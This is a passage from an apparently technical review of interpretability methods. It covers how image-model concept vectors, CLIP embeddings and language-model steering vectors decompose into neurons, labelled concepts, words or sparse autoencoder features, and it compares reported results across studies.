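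Keeping the sparse autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA helped little. For most types of sparse autoencoder, the correlation between recovered and true strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with about 0.75 to 0.95 for the method that learned its own dictionary. Changing λ made little difference. The main problem was that the decoder directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, their average cosine with the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. An autoencoder that activated the correct number of latents, about 10, chose a correct one only 3% of the time. One type learned good directions with only 100 features, but it lost this advantage in larger dictionaries. The alternating method also failed in larger dictionaries, and its correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

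A better solver can therefore give more accurate coefficients for the features in a dictionary, but it cannot correct features that point the wrong way. The true features in real language models are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare only how well the results classified text. On eight tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the alternating method averaged 95.8%, a probe on the raw activations 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. None of these tasks held back particular combinations of concepts, so it is still unknown how large the failure on new combinations is in real models.

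## Concepts in image models as sums of neurons, labelled objects and words

In 2018, two groups decomposed concept vectors in image classifiers, one into neurons and the other into labelled objects. Neurons are already part of the network but have no names. Using named objects meant that people had to outline them in thousands of photographs. In 2024, a third group avoided this work by using words instead.

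### Neurons

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks. Each neuron in such a network responds to one visual pattern and outputs a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Engineers call these neurons filters, but statisticians use "filter" for something different, a method of extracting a signal.

Many researchers at the time explained a network by finding a neuron for each concept, usually by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested whether one neuron is enough. They used Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each concept, they found the best single neuron in a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and then learned a weight for every neuron in the layer. These weights form a linear probe. They are also the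 coefficients for writing the probe as a sum of neurons, because each neuron has its own coordinate and doesn't overlap with the others.

In one task, the probe used each neuron's average activation to predict whether an image contained the concept. In the other, it predicted which pixels belonged to the concept. To do this, it counted a neuron as "on" wherever the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%, and added up the weights of the neurons that were on.

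On the pixel task, the weighted sum matched or beat the best single neuron for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. On the other task, it did so for 85% to 90% of concepts in every layer. For some concepts, including simple colours, the sum did up to four times as well. Most of the concepts for which a single neuron did better had few training images or covered less than 1% of the picture, so the cause is probably badly trained weights rather than the concept being represented by one neuron.

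To find out how many neurons a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only those with the largest weights, retrained the probe and checked where performance levelled off. In the fifth layer, which has 256 neurons, the probe needed about 8 neurons to mark the pixels of materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. To recognise that an image contained a concept, it needed about 15 for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. These counts depend on the training as well as the network. For materials and parts, performance fell when the probe had more neurons, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to unstable learning.

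Individual neurons also responded to several concepts. Neuron 66 in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might still call one concept. It is harder to find one name for a neuron that responded to both apples and sports, which O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) describe in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. They found it in a later classifier, Inception V3. They grouped the 100 images that activated it most and averaged the activations in each group. This gave one direction for apples and another for sports, each a combination of many neurons.

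The weights showed which concepts the layer represents similarly. On the pixel task, the vectors closest to "dog" were "cat", with a cosine of 0.81, and "horse", with 0.73. On the image task they were "muzzle" and "paw", although the network, layer and concept were the same. The results probably differed because a picture of a dog nearly always shows a muzzle too, so the two image-level probes learned from many of the same photographs. Fong and Vedaldi also tried vector arithmetic, as in the king-and-queen example from word embeddings. The vector for "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" came closest to "sky", but with a cosine of only 0.17, against 0.10 for "patio".

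A neuron's weight roughly indicated how well it did alone. From the third layer on, the two were significantly correlated for about 80% of concepts, with negative weights counted as zero. A reader still learns little from a large weight on neuron 66 without knowing what that neuron responds to.

### Labelled objects

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, also from 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the neurons with directions that already had names. They wanted to explain the class weight vectors of classifiers that recognise kinds of place, such as "living room" or "airport".

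Their dictionary came from 660 objects and object parts in Broden. For each one they trained a linear probe to detect it at a given position in the image, then subtracted a mean from the probe's weight vector and scaled the result to length 1.

The fit is greedy. For each class, it starts with an empty sum and tries adding each concept in the dictionary. Each trial refits all the coefficients by least squares, constrained to be positive, and the concept that leaves the smallest residual is added to the sum. The search then repeats with the remaining concepts. This takes more computation than orthogonal matching pursuit, which compares candidates only by their dot products with the residual, but it accounts for the overlap between concepts before choosing one. Zhou and colleagues ruled out negative coefficients because they found "not a sofa" harder to understand than "sofa". Researchers who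 study steering vectors dispute this choice.

The same sum that splits up the score of a probe also splits up the score of an individual photograph. Concept i contributes cᵢ(fᵢ·a), where a is the photograph's activation, and the residual contributes r·a. "Sofa" can therefore have a large coefficient for "living room" and still contribute little to the score of a picture with no sofa. Since a is the average of the activations at all positions, each term can also be divided by position and drawn as a heatmap over the image.

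### Reading the topiary garden

One photograph that the network classified as "topiary garden" has these contributions:

| Concept | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

Topiary is made from hedges, so hedges are expected in the sum, but "tail" and "sheep" are less obvious. Gardeners often clip topiary into animals, so the network may have learned that animal shapes in green foliage indicate this kind of garden. The numbers are compatible with this reasonable guess but don't establish it. They show only that adding some of the "tail" and "sheep" vectors brings the sum closer to the class vector, and that this photograph's activation has a positive dot product with both.

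A reading along "sheep" can be positive without a sheep, or even the shape of one, in the picture, because fᵢ·a includes whatever else overlaps with the direction, as with the dog and the wolf. The "sheep" probe was trained on photographs of woolly animals that often stand on grass, so its vector could partly represent dense, rounded texture or lawn. The heatmap is a first check. If the sheep term is concentrated on a hedge in the shape of an animal, that suggests it responds to the shape, and if it covers every round bush, that suggests it responds to the texture. A better check would use photographs of topiary clipped into cones and spheres. If "sheep" contributed just as much there, its contribution would not depend on an animal shape.

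The 4.53% is the share of "sheep" in one particular sum, so removing the sheep-like part of the picture would not necessarily lower the score by that much. If "sheep" were missing from the dictionary, the fit would assign its share to a similar concept or to the residual.

The residual is the largest entry in the table, even though this photograph is one of the better cases. For the 50-layer network ResNet50, the residual averaged 65.9%. A larger dictionary would presumably reduce it, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it might never reach zero, because a network can rely on visual features that match no natural human concept.

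They also used the method to compare networks. VGG16 and ResNet18, for example, both correctly labelled the same photographs of a crosswalk and a market. "Airplane" contributed to VGG16's answer for the crosswalk and "sofa" to its answer for the market, while ResNet18's concepts were more relevant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may have been right for the wrong reasons. That is possible, but each network needs its own probes, and VGG16's were less accurate (a mean average precision of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for ResNet18). If the airplane probe also responded to tarmac, "airplane" would appear to contribute to the crosswalk answer even if the class vector were sensible.

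The interpretation is more convincing for a photograph of a recreation room that both networks misclassified. ResNet18 classified it as "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing". VGG16 labelled it "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". The table was covered with playing cards, which are easy to mistake for paper or a map.

To see whether people found the explanations reasonable, the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare two explanations of the same prediction, with 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods. On average, the workers preferred interpretable basis decomposition to two methods that draw a single heatmap and to one that lists named neurons. A typical comment on a rejected explanation was "Robot A has features that are not attributes of a locker room". This worker judged the explanation by what locker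 rooms contain, so if the network had relied on something odd, the worker could have rejected a correct explanation for showing it.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the explanations' accuracy. The workers saw explanations from two networks that had made the same prediction, and they rated ResNet50 as more reasonable than three weaker networks. When the other network was a mirrored copy of ResNet50, they rated the two about equal. So the explanations reflect something about a network's quality, though Grad-CAM, a heatmap method with no named concepts, did about as well or only slightly worse.

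### Words

OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Its text encoder can therefore supply a vector for any phrase, which made labelled photographs unnecessary. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) built a dictionary from the captions used to train most versions of CLIP. It contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after near-duplicates were removed.

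SpLiCE writes an image's vector as a weighted sum of these entries, using the lasso with non-negative coefficients. It sets the penalty so that 5 to 20 entries remain. For photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the leading entries are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe the breed fairly well.

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together would guarantee such a sum:

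1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts.
2. CLIP's vectors depend on those concepts and not on incidental details, such as lighting or the choice between two synonyms.
3. The vectors are linear in the concepts, so an image with twice as much of a concept has twice as much of its direction.
4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same concepts.

Suppose an image contains concepts in amounts ω₁, ω₂ and so on. The second condition means we can ignore everything else about the image. The third means the image's vector is ω₁ times the vector for concept 1, plus ω₂ times the vector for concept 2, and so on. The fourth means each of those concept vectors can come from text instead of images, and the first means the sum has few terms. The full proof also assumes that a single word's vector is the vector of the concept it names.

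Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that the conditions hold exactly. The fourth condition fails in the raw model, where images and texts occupy separate regions of the space (the *modality gap*). SpLiCE reduces this gap by subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector.

In a small test of the third condition, they pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank one and found the weighted sum of the two original vectors closest to the combined image's vector. The best weights were close to one half each, as expected if CLIP were linear. However, the cosine between the sum and the combined image's vector was only about 0.76, so the sum accounted for about 58% of that vector's squared length. For two pieces of text joined together, the cosine was 0.88, or 77% of the squared length. CLIP is therefore only roughly linear, even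 when the summed vectors come from the exact images in the combination rather than from words describing them.

### Swimwear and glasses

SpLiCE can also summarise a whole collection of images by averaging their coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues applied it to CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. For the class "woman", "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest entries. For "man", the only clothing entries in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the 600 photographs of women and confirmed that the data was biased, finding at least 70 women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

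Sometimes an entry does not match the photographs. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for photographs of kimonos in ImageNet, although all of them showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. A reader has to look at the images to tell whether an entry describes the photographs, as the swimwear entry does, or CLIP, as the doll entry does.

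To test whether the entries carry the information that their names suggest, the researchers set the coefficients of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for images from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They then classified the edited vectors by comparing them with text labels, which is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no training on the task.

| | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
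|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP vectors | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| SpLiCE sums | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| SpLiCE sums without the two entries | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The edit mainly reduced accuracy on glasses, as intended. The remaining accuracy of 0.69 suggests that some information about glasses survived, probably in related entries. With a linear probe in place of the text labels, glasses accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59, but gender accuracy also fell, from 0.89 to 0.85.

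The same kind of edit can correct some of a probe's mistakes. In a set of bird photographs where land birds nearly always appear in front of land, a probe recognised only 48% of the water birds pictured on land. Removing entries such as "bamboo" and "forest" raised this to 60%.

These edits change SpLiCE's reconstruction, which omits the residual. They show where the reconstruction encodes information about glasses, but they are weaker evidence of where CLIP encodes it.

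### Why a poor copy can classify well

The residual matters here because SpLiCE's sums are not good copies of the original vectors. Bhalla and colleagues compared their dictionary of words with 15,000 random directions. The words often did no better on cosine similarity to the original vector, but they did far better in zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 entries, SpLiCE's accuracy was 0.66 on a set of scenes where CLIP scored 0.67, and both scored 0.96 on another set. The gap was larger on VOC2007, a set of everyday objects, where SpLiCE scored 0.83 and CLIP 0.92.

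To see how both results can be true, consider how CLIP classifies. It takes the dot product of the image's vector z with a text vector t for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the highest. If ẑ is SpLiCE's sum and r the residual, then

t·z = t·ẑ + t·r

Dropping the residual r can change the chosen label only if t·r differs between labels, so even a long residual doesn't matter if the labels don't differ along its direction. SpLiCE's dictionary comes from the same text encoder as the labels, so it tends to capture the part of z that text can distinguish. A random dictionary's fit is spread over all 512 dimensions, most of which hardly affect the choice of label.

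Random directions also approximate a vector better than one might expect. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically accounts for about 3% of its squared length. Twenty chosen greedily account for roughly 45%, a cosine of about 0.67, even though none of them means anything. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition has found the right concepts.

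Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic noise, which violates their second condition. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, attribute it to the modality gap. They think images and texts are arranged so differently in the space that no sum of word vectors could fully reproduce an image's vector. If they are right, the missing part may contain meaningful content that word vectors cannot express. Classification accuracy cannot show which explanation is correct, because it tests only the distinctions between the labels in use.

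Their method, GRACE, learns one decomposition for the whole space instead of trying to copy each vector. A small network adjusts how much each word counts for a given image, and a single rotation moves the word vectors to the images' region. Training rewards sums that preserve the similarities between images. Peirone and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement in agreement with human perception on one benchmark and a 7.5% improvement on EgoMCQ, a test of how faithful the reconstructions are. *SCoCCA* (2026) addresses the gap earlier, by learning the dictionary from matched pairs of images and texts, and then uses the lasso as SpLiCE does.

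Another option is to build a classifier that doesn't use the residual. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) extract directions from CLIP's image encoder with a sparse autoencoder and use language models to describe them. They choose a set of descriptions whose text vectors reconstruct the images well. Each image is represented as a sum of a few of these vectors, found by greedy pursuit, and a linear layer classifies the image from that sum alone. The classifier's accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 tasks, compared with 87.38% for a probe on the full vectors and 85.72% for LaBo, an earlier concept-based method. For these tasks, at least, the residual contained little information that a classifier needs.

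The concepts therefore account for everything this classifier uses, whereas named concepts left nearly half of the topiary garden's score unexplained. But it is a new classifier, and Gong and colleagues filter its concepts by instructing the language model to give low scores to "shortcuts", such as descriptions of the background. This makes the explanations more sensible, but it also makes it harder to discover that a model recognises zebras by the grass. Some of the remaining names are doubtful. For example, one Tibetan terrier was classified correctly partly because of the concept "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

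### The vector of an image and the vector of a concept

SpLiCE decomposes the activation for one image, so its coefficients describe what is in that image. Net2Vec and interpretable basis decomposition, both from 2018, decompose a vector that stands for a concept, so their coefficients describe how the network detects that concept. If SpLiCE decomposes a photograph of an elephant into "elephant", "dust" and "tree", this does not show that CLIP uses dust or trees to recognise elephants.

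Averaging over many images brings the two closer together. For example, comparing the swimwear entries for "woman" and "man" informally decomposes the mean difference between the two classes. This is approximate, because the lasso's coefficients for an average vector are not the average of its coefficients for the individual vectors. The mean difference also reflects everything that differs between the two sets of photographs. The comparison shows that the women in CIFAR100 wear more swimwear than the men, but not whether a classifier trained on these photographs uses that difference.

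CLIP's vector for the concept "woman" is the text vector it uses as a label. Decomposing it with SpLiCE's dictionary would be uninformative, since the dictionary contains the word "woman" and the shortest sum is that word alone. Decomposition is more useful for vectors that don't correspond to a word. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) decomposes text vectors before and after an automatic procedure has tuned the prompt, and compares the coefficients. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses no images. It writes directions from CLIP's weight matrices as short non-negative sums of word vectors, which describe the model rather than any particular picture. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) learns one linear map that gives concept strengths for both images and class labels.

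### Names that go missing

A SpLiCE sum is incomplete even as an inventory of an image. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, checked 174 of its words against 3,982 test images that a multimodal language model had labelled. On average, a word's coefficient was zero in 92.7% of the images that showed its concept, and 41 of the words had a coefficient of zero in all such images. Usually, a word is missing because another has taken its place. The lasso favours short sums, and once "tiger" is included, adding "animal" barely improves the fit.

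They also measured how often a word's coefficient is higher for an image with the concept than for one without it, counting ties as half. The result was 0.536, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A word that appeared in 7.3% of the images that show its concept and in none of the others would score 0.5365, so almost all of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from missing words rather than wrong ones. A word's presence in a SpLiCE sum is therefore evidence about the image, but we can conclude almost nothing from its absence. This is one reason to trust the presence of "swimwear" for women more than its absence for men, and a likely reason why information about glasses remained after two entries were removed.

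Zhou and Gerych address this by making substitution harder. They merge synonyms into a dictionary of 256 concepts, label every image for every concept, and estimate each concept's direction while holding the others constant. They then train small networks on top of a CLIP-like model to push the directions towards right angles. The typical overlap between two directions was 0.057, compared with 0.124 when they did the same with mean differences. In another test, they added up the directions of ten attributes of an image and used the sum to search for that image among 278. The image was in the top five 72.8% of the time, up from 62.0%, and ordinary matching of images with captions hardly changed.

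The new directions scored 0.868 at detecting their own concepts, far above SpLiCE. Plain mean differences scored 0.907, because they can also pick up whatever tends to accompany a concept. Zhou and Gerych accepted the lower score in exchange for coefficients that each come closer to measuring one thing. Their coefficients also describe a reshaped space rather than the original model's.

Nguyen and colleagues use the relation between "tiger" and "animal" instead of suppressing it. Their dictionary contains the differences between each category and the one above it, so a cat is "animal", plus what distinguishes mammals from other animals, plus what distinguishes cats from other mammals. The search starts at the top of the hierarchy and may only move down one branch at a time, keeping several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong. It can't return both "animal" and "vehicle" for a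 cat. On three sets of photographs, it found more of the correct concepts and fewer incorrect ones than ordinary greedy pursuit. However, every image must fit on a single path, so the method can't also represent the grass behind the cat. Any mistakes in the hierarchy also carry over into the results.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, remove the need for a decomposition by changing the model. They train CLIP from the start with 72 times as many output dimensions and set all negative outputs to zero. Only 0.66% of the 55,296 outputs are active for a typical input, so the vector is already a short list. Zero-shot accuracy, averaged over six standard benchmarks, was 0.5 points higher than that of an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. Retrieval was worse, with the right caption ranked first for 59.9% of images instead of 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse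 model mostly encodes the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several. The outputs are unlabelled, as Net2Vec's neurons were, but each one responds to text as well as images, which makes it easier to find a word for it.

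## Steering vectors in language models as sums of sparse autoencoder features

A steering vector's coefficients on sparse autoencoder features should show which features the vector strengthens and which it weakens when added to a model's activations.

Many steering vectors come from a method called *contrastive activation addition*. Researchers collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other doesn't. They make two copies of each question, append a different answer letter to each, record the model's activation at each letter, and subtract one activation from the other. The steering vector v is the average of these differences over all the questions.

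Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that when a steering vector v is fed to a sparse autoencoder's encoder, the labels of the active latents bear very little relation to v. The encoder can take v as input because v has as many entries as an activation from the same layer, and several open models have public sparse autoencoders with labelled latents.

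### An all-zero vector gives almost the same list

Their main example is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They used 340 pairs of prompts and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One question is whether the model consents to a change that will make it less helpful to users who don't pay. The sparse autoencoder, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, has 16,384 latents, of which about 173 are active on a typical token.

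Mayne and colleagues encoded the corrigibility vector, then a vector of zeros, which contains no features at all. These are the five strongest latents for each:

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

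The encoder computes σ(E·a + p), so for a zero vector only the offsets p remain. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so E·v changes these offsets only slightly. The corrigibility vector adds about 6 to the offset of 89 for latent 4888 and subtracts about 1 for latent 7589. Only for latent 12695 does v contribute at least half of the activation. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and latents 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second each time.

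Scaling v to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't solve the problem. Activations in this layer share a default component that is present on any text. This component is strongly negative along the encoder direction of latent 4888, and the latent's large positive offset cancels it, so the latent stays near zero on typical text. Activations from both sets of prompts contain the default component, so subtracting one set from the other removes it and leaves nothing to balance the offset. Multiplying v by 10 raises its contribution from 6 to 60 but leaves the offset at 89.

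Adding an average activation to v before encoding it would restore the balance, but the encoder still could not show a decrease in a latent that is already at zero.

### Features that steering turns down

A sparse autoencoder's latents cannot be negative. This suits activations, because a feature that is missing from a text has a strength of zero. But a steering vector is the difference between activations on positive and negative prompts, so its coefficient on a latent is negative whenever the latent is stronger on the negative prompts. Mayne and colleagues found that, for corrigibility, 51.2% of the latents that fired on either set of prompts were stronger on the negative ones. Among the 100 latents that differed most between the two sets, between 44 and 58 were stronger on the negative prompts for each of the seven behaviours.

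A share of about half is unsurprising. Researchers who want less of a behaviour add −v instead of v, which reverses the sign of every coefficient. A method that allows only positive coefficients describes v and −v with different features, although the two vectors lie on the same line.

The missing features can also reappear under other names. Latent 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so v should contain a negative amount of it. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either set. The two point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82. To see what happens, suppose that v is exactly −1 times the direction of latent 14004. Its dot product with latent 3517 is then

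−1 × −0.82 = 0.82

If the encoder's directions resemble the decoder's, the encoder gives feature 14004 a strength of zero and feature 3517 a positive strength. A reader would conclude that steering adds a feature hardly present in any of the prompts.

Replacing the encoder with a non-negative solver would not prevent this. In the simplified example, 0.82 times latent 3517 accounts for 67% of v's squared length, so the solver would select it too. A solver that allows both signs finds the right answer here, but with real vectors, near-opposite directions can produce two sums that fit about equally well.

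Mayne and colleagues also ask whether a steering vector has a single correct description. If latent 14004 has a strength of 5 in some activation and steering subtracts 3, leaving 2, then "less of 14004" describes the change well. If the latent is absent, the same subtraction pushes the activation in the direction opposite to 14004's. If a later layer measures latent 3517 with a dot product, that measurement would rise by 3 × 0.82 = 2.46, and "more of 3517" might be the better description. They raise this possibility but do not test it.

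### When a negative coefficient is readable

The 2018 work on decomposing image classifiers' class vectors ruled out negative coefficients because "not a sofa" is harder to understand than "sofa". *BehaviorBox* (2025), which finds the kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, also keeps its features non-negative, on the grounds that features should be additive. Zheng and colleagues instead define a steering vector as a list of changes in feature strength, where a negative number means less of a feature.

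Banning negative coefficients makes sense for a single activation, because a feature can be present or absent but can't be present in a negative amount. For a steering vector, the ban discards about half of the description. If the feature was active on the negative prompts, as latent 14004 was, a negative coefficient can be read as "less of this feature". If the feature was inactive on both the positive and negative prompts, a large coefficient of either sign is suspect, because it probably comes from overlap with another feature.

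Class vectors are harder to write as sums without negative terms. A bathtub is presumably evidence against "living room", and such a sum leaves that evidence in the residual or assigns it to other objects. Omitting negative terms makes the sum easier to read, but it then lists only the evidence for a class.

Recent methods for designing steering vectors often allow both positive and negative coefficients. The formula for the coefficients in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* does not restrict their sign. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, the encoder's outputs are non-negative, but the steering directions are signed sums of decoder directions. If steering with such a sum works, this shows only that a few decoder directions are useful together, not that any one of them represents a single concept.

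### Replacing the encoder

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an early alternative in April 2024, in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Lewis Smith's part of the update proposes discarding the encoder and finding coefficients for the decoder directions by *gradient pursuit*. This variant of orthogonal matching pursuit replaces the exact least-squares step with an approximate one that takes less computation. It avoids the encoder's offsets, and on ordinary activations it preserved the model's predictions better than the encoder did with the same number of latents. The two methods' results agreed closely for strong latents but hardly at all for weak ones. Smith did not test the method on steering vectors, however, and his version sets negative coefficients to zero.

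*Extracting SAE Task Features for In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to *task vectors*. A language model that sees "hot → cold, tall → short" will continue with antonyms. Averaging its activations at the arrow over many such prompts gives a vector that can make the model produce antonyms without any examples. In Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, passing this vector through the autoencoder removed much of its effect, and a vector that makes the model translate English words into Spanish lost almost all of its effect.

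Unmodified gradient pursuit did not work on these vectors. In some cases, roughly the first 30 latents it chose fire on most text. This may be because a task vector is an average of activations rather than a difference, so it still contains the default component.

Kharlapenko and colleagues solved this by choosing latents according to the model's performance. They started from the encoder's coefficients, added the resulting vector to the model, and adjusted the coefficients to make correct answers more likely while penalizing their total size. This reduced the number of active latents from about 100 to between 8 and 15. The new vector steered at least as well as the original and also worked in earlier layers. Although the new translation vector came from single words, it did better than the original on whole sentences, where the model's loss was 14.68 instead of 18.13.

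Many of the remaining latents were interpretable. For example, one group of antonym latents fires just before the second word of a pair. Adding a single task latent usually improved the model's performance on that task or a related one, but often worsened its performance on other tasks.

The improvement is also a reason for caution, because an exact description of a vector would steer exactly as well as the vector itself. A description that steers better must differ from the original. Training uses the original vector only as a starting point and then optimizes for success at the task. The resulting coefficients therefore show one set of latents that is sufficient for the task, but the original vector may work differently. Kharlapenko and colleagues rate the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. The starting point still matters, since training from random coefficients failed.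 In a later paper, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025), Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues again report that a sparse sum of latents approximates task vectors well.

Unmodified gradient pursuit did better in a follow-up post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*. Two latents were enough to rebuild a direction in Phi-3 Mini that controls whether the model refuses requests. The rebuilt direction affected refusal at least as strongly as the original, without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge. One of the two latents fires mostly on apologies. Encoding harmless and harmful prompts separately, then subtracting the averages, gave the same two latents. This agreement is better evidence about the direction than the steering result is, because the second method never uses the direction. The steering test was also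 small, with 100 prompts and one model as judge.

A sycophancy vector was harder to rebuild. A version built from three latents hardly changed the substance of the model's answers. When asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal, the model first agreed but then called it a bad idea. One of the three latents fires after the answer to a multiple-choice question, so the sycophancy vector may partly represent the format of the questions that produced it. In two Gemma models, no sparse combination of latents reproduced the vector's effect.

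### Encoding before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues suggest changing the order of the steps. Researchers would encode the activation for every prompt, average the latents over each set, and subtract the averages:

δ = z̄₁ − z̄₀

The encoder then sees only ordinary activations, for which its offsets are correct, and δ can have negative entries. If ε̄₁ and ε̄₀ are the sparse autoencoder's average errors on the two sets, the steering vector is exactly

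v = D·δ + (ε̄₁ − ε̄₀)

Errors that are the same for both sets cancel. But if the dictionary has no good feature for the concept, much of the concept can end up in the second term. The equation always holds, so it isn't evidence that δ captures what makes v work. To test that, researchers have to steer with D·δ and compare the results with those from v.

Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda had already tried this in the DeepMind update, using GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI. They made their vector by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". They measured how often the steered model used wedding-related words and how much the vector disturbed its predictions on ordinary text. The rebuilt vector, D·δ, did worse than the original at medium steering strengths and slightly better at low and high ones.

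The latents with the largest coefficients included two for weddings and others for "talk", "about" and "constantly". When Conmy and Nanda kept only the latents from the positive sentence that had a clear meaning, steering became much worse. Including the top three to five latents active only on the negative sentence improved it drastically. These latents seemed to correspond to interpretable directions on the word "constantly", but Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them mattered so much. Even so, a description of this vector without negative terms would leave out something important.

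Anger was a simpler case, with one latent making up 16% of the total latent activity on the word "Anger". Its top examples were clearly about anger. Adding that latent alone worked better than adding the original "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. The best results used more than 30 times the latent's normal strength, so they show the effect of greatly amplifying it more than its role in the original vector.

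Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, provide a larger comparison. They asked models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, which the steering vector had to supply. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by a standard measure of translation quality. These are averages over 12 languages:

| Model | Original vector | Rebuilt by encoding, then subtracting | A few selected latents |
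|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 4.7 | 23.4 |

The rebuilt vectors kept about 96% of the original score on the Gemma models and 21% on Llama. The last column shows that Llama's dictionary did contain useful directions for language. To find them, Wong and colleagues looked for latents active in every sentence of the target language, then removed those also active in every string of random tokens. In Llama, this usually left fewer than five latents per language. Without the second step, Llama's score was about 19 times lower, because latents unrelated to language dominated the vector. The selected latents all have positive coefficients, so steering towards a language doesn't require suppressing any latents.

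The text used to train the sparse autoencoder also affects steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) builds language vectors by averaging latents and subtracting, and compares autoencoders trained on English text with otherwise identical ones trained on many languages. The multilingual autoencoders improved steering more in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama-3.1-8B. An English-only autoencoder may lack good features for other languages, which would leave more of each language vector in the error term.

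Choosing latents by how much their average strength differs between the two sets of examples can also produce a better vector than the original. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the latents that differed most, adding those that were stronger on the positive examples and subtracting the others. This beat the original vector in five of six comparisons across two models and three tasks. The largest gain was on sentiment in Llama-2-7B, where the success rate rose from 45% to 60%.

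Liu and colleagues then varied the selection over 32 trials, each time keeping the top 50 latents and drawing another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to *feature splitting*, in which a sparse autoencoder divides one concept among several similar latents. Whatever the reason, different lists of latents can steer about equally well, so successfully rebuilding v from one list does not prove that the list is the right description of v.

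### Removing irrelevant latents

A partial decomposition can be useful even when rebuilding the whole vector fails. Conmy and Nanda found that their wedding vector contained latents for spaces, because they had added spaces to make the two sentences equally long. Subtracting two of these latents' directions from the original vector improved steering and left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part that the dictionary could not reconstruct.

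Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, automate this. They encode all the examples, keep the k latents whose average strength differs most between the two sets, and set the rest to zero. They then decode the result, add back the sparse autoencoder's error, and compute a concept vector from the cleaned activations. For the mean difference, this is the same as subtracting the small terms:

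v′ = v − (sum of δᵢfᵢ over the removed latents)

A latent with the same average activation in both sets contributes nothing to the mean-difference vector v, but its variation across examples can still affect the weights a probe learns.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each number is the percentage-point increase in the share of answers that showed the desired behaviour. The cleaned columns give the best result from four values of k.

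| Behaviour | Mean difference | Cleaned | Probe | Cleaned |
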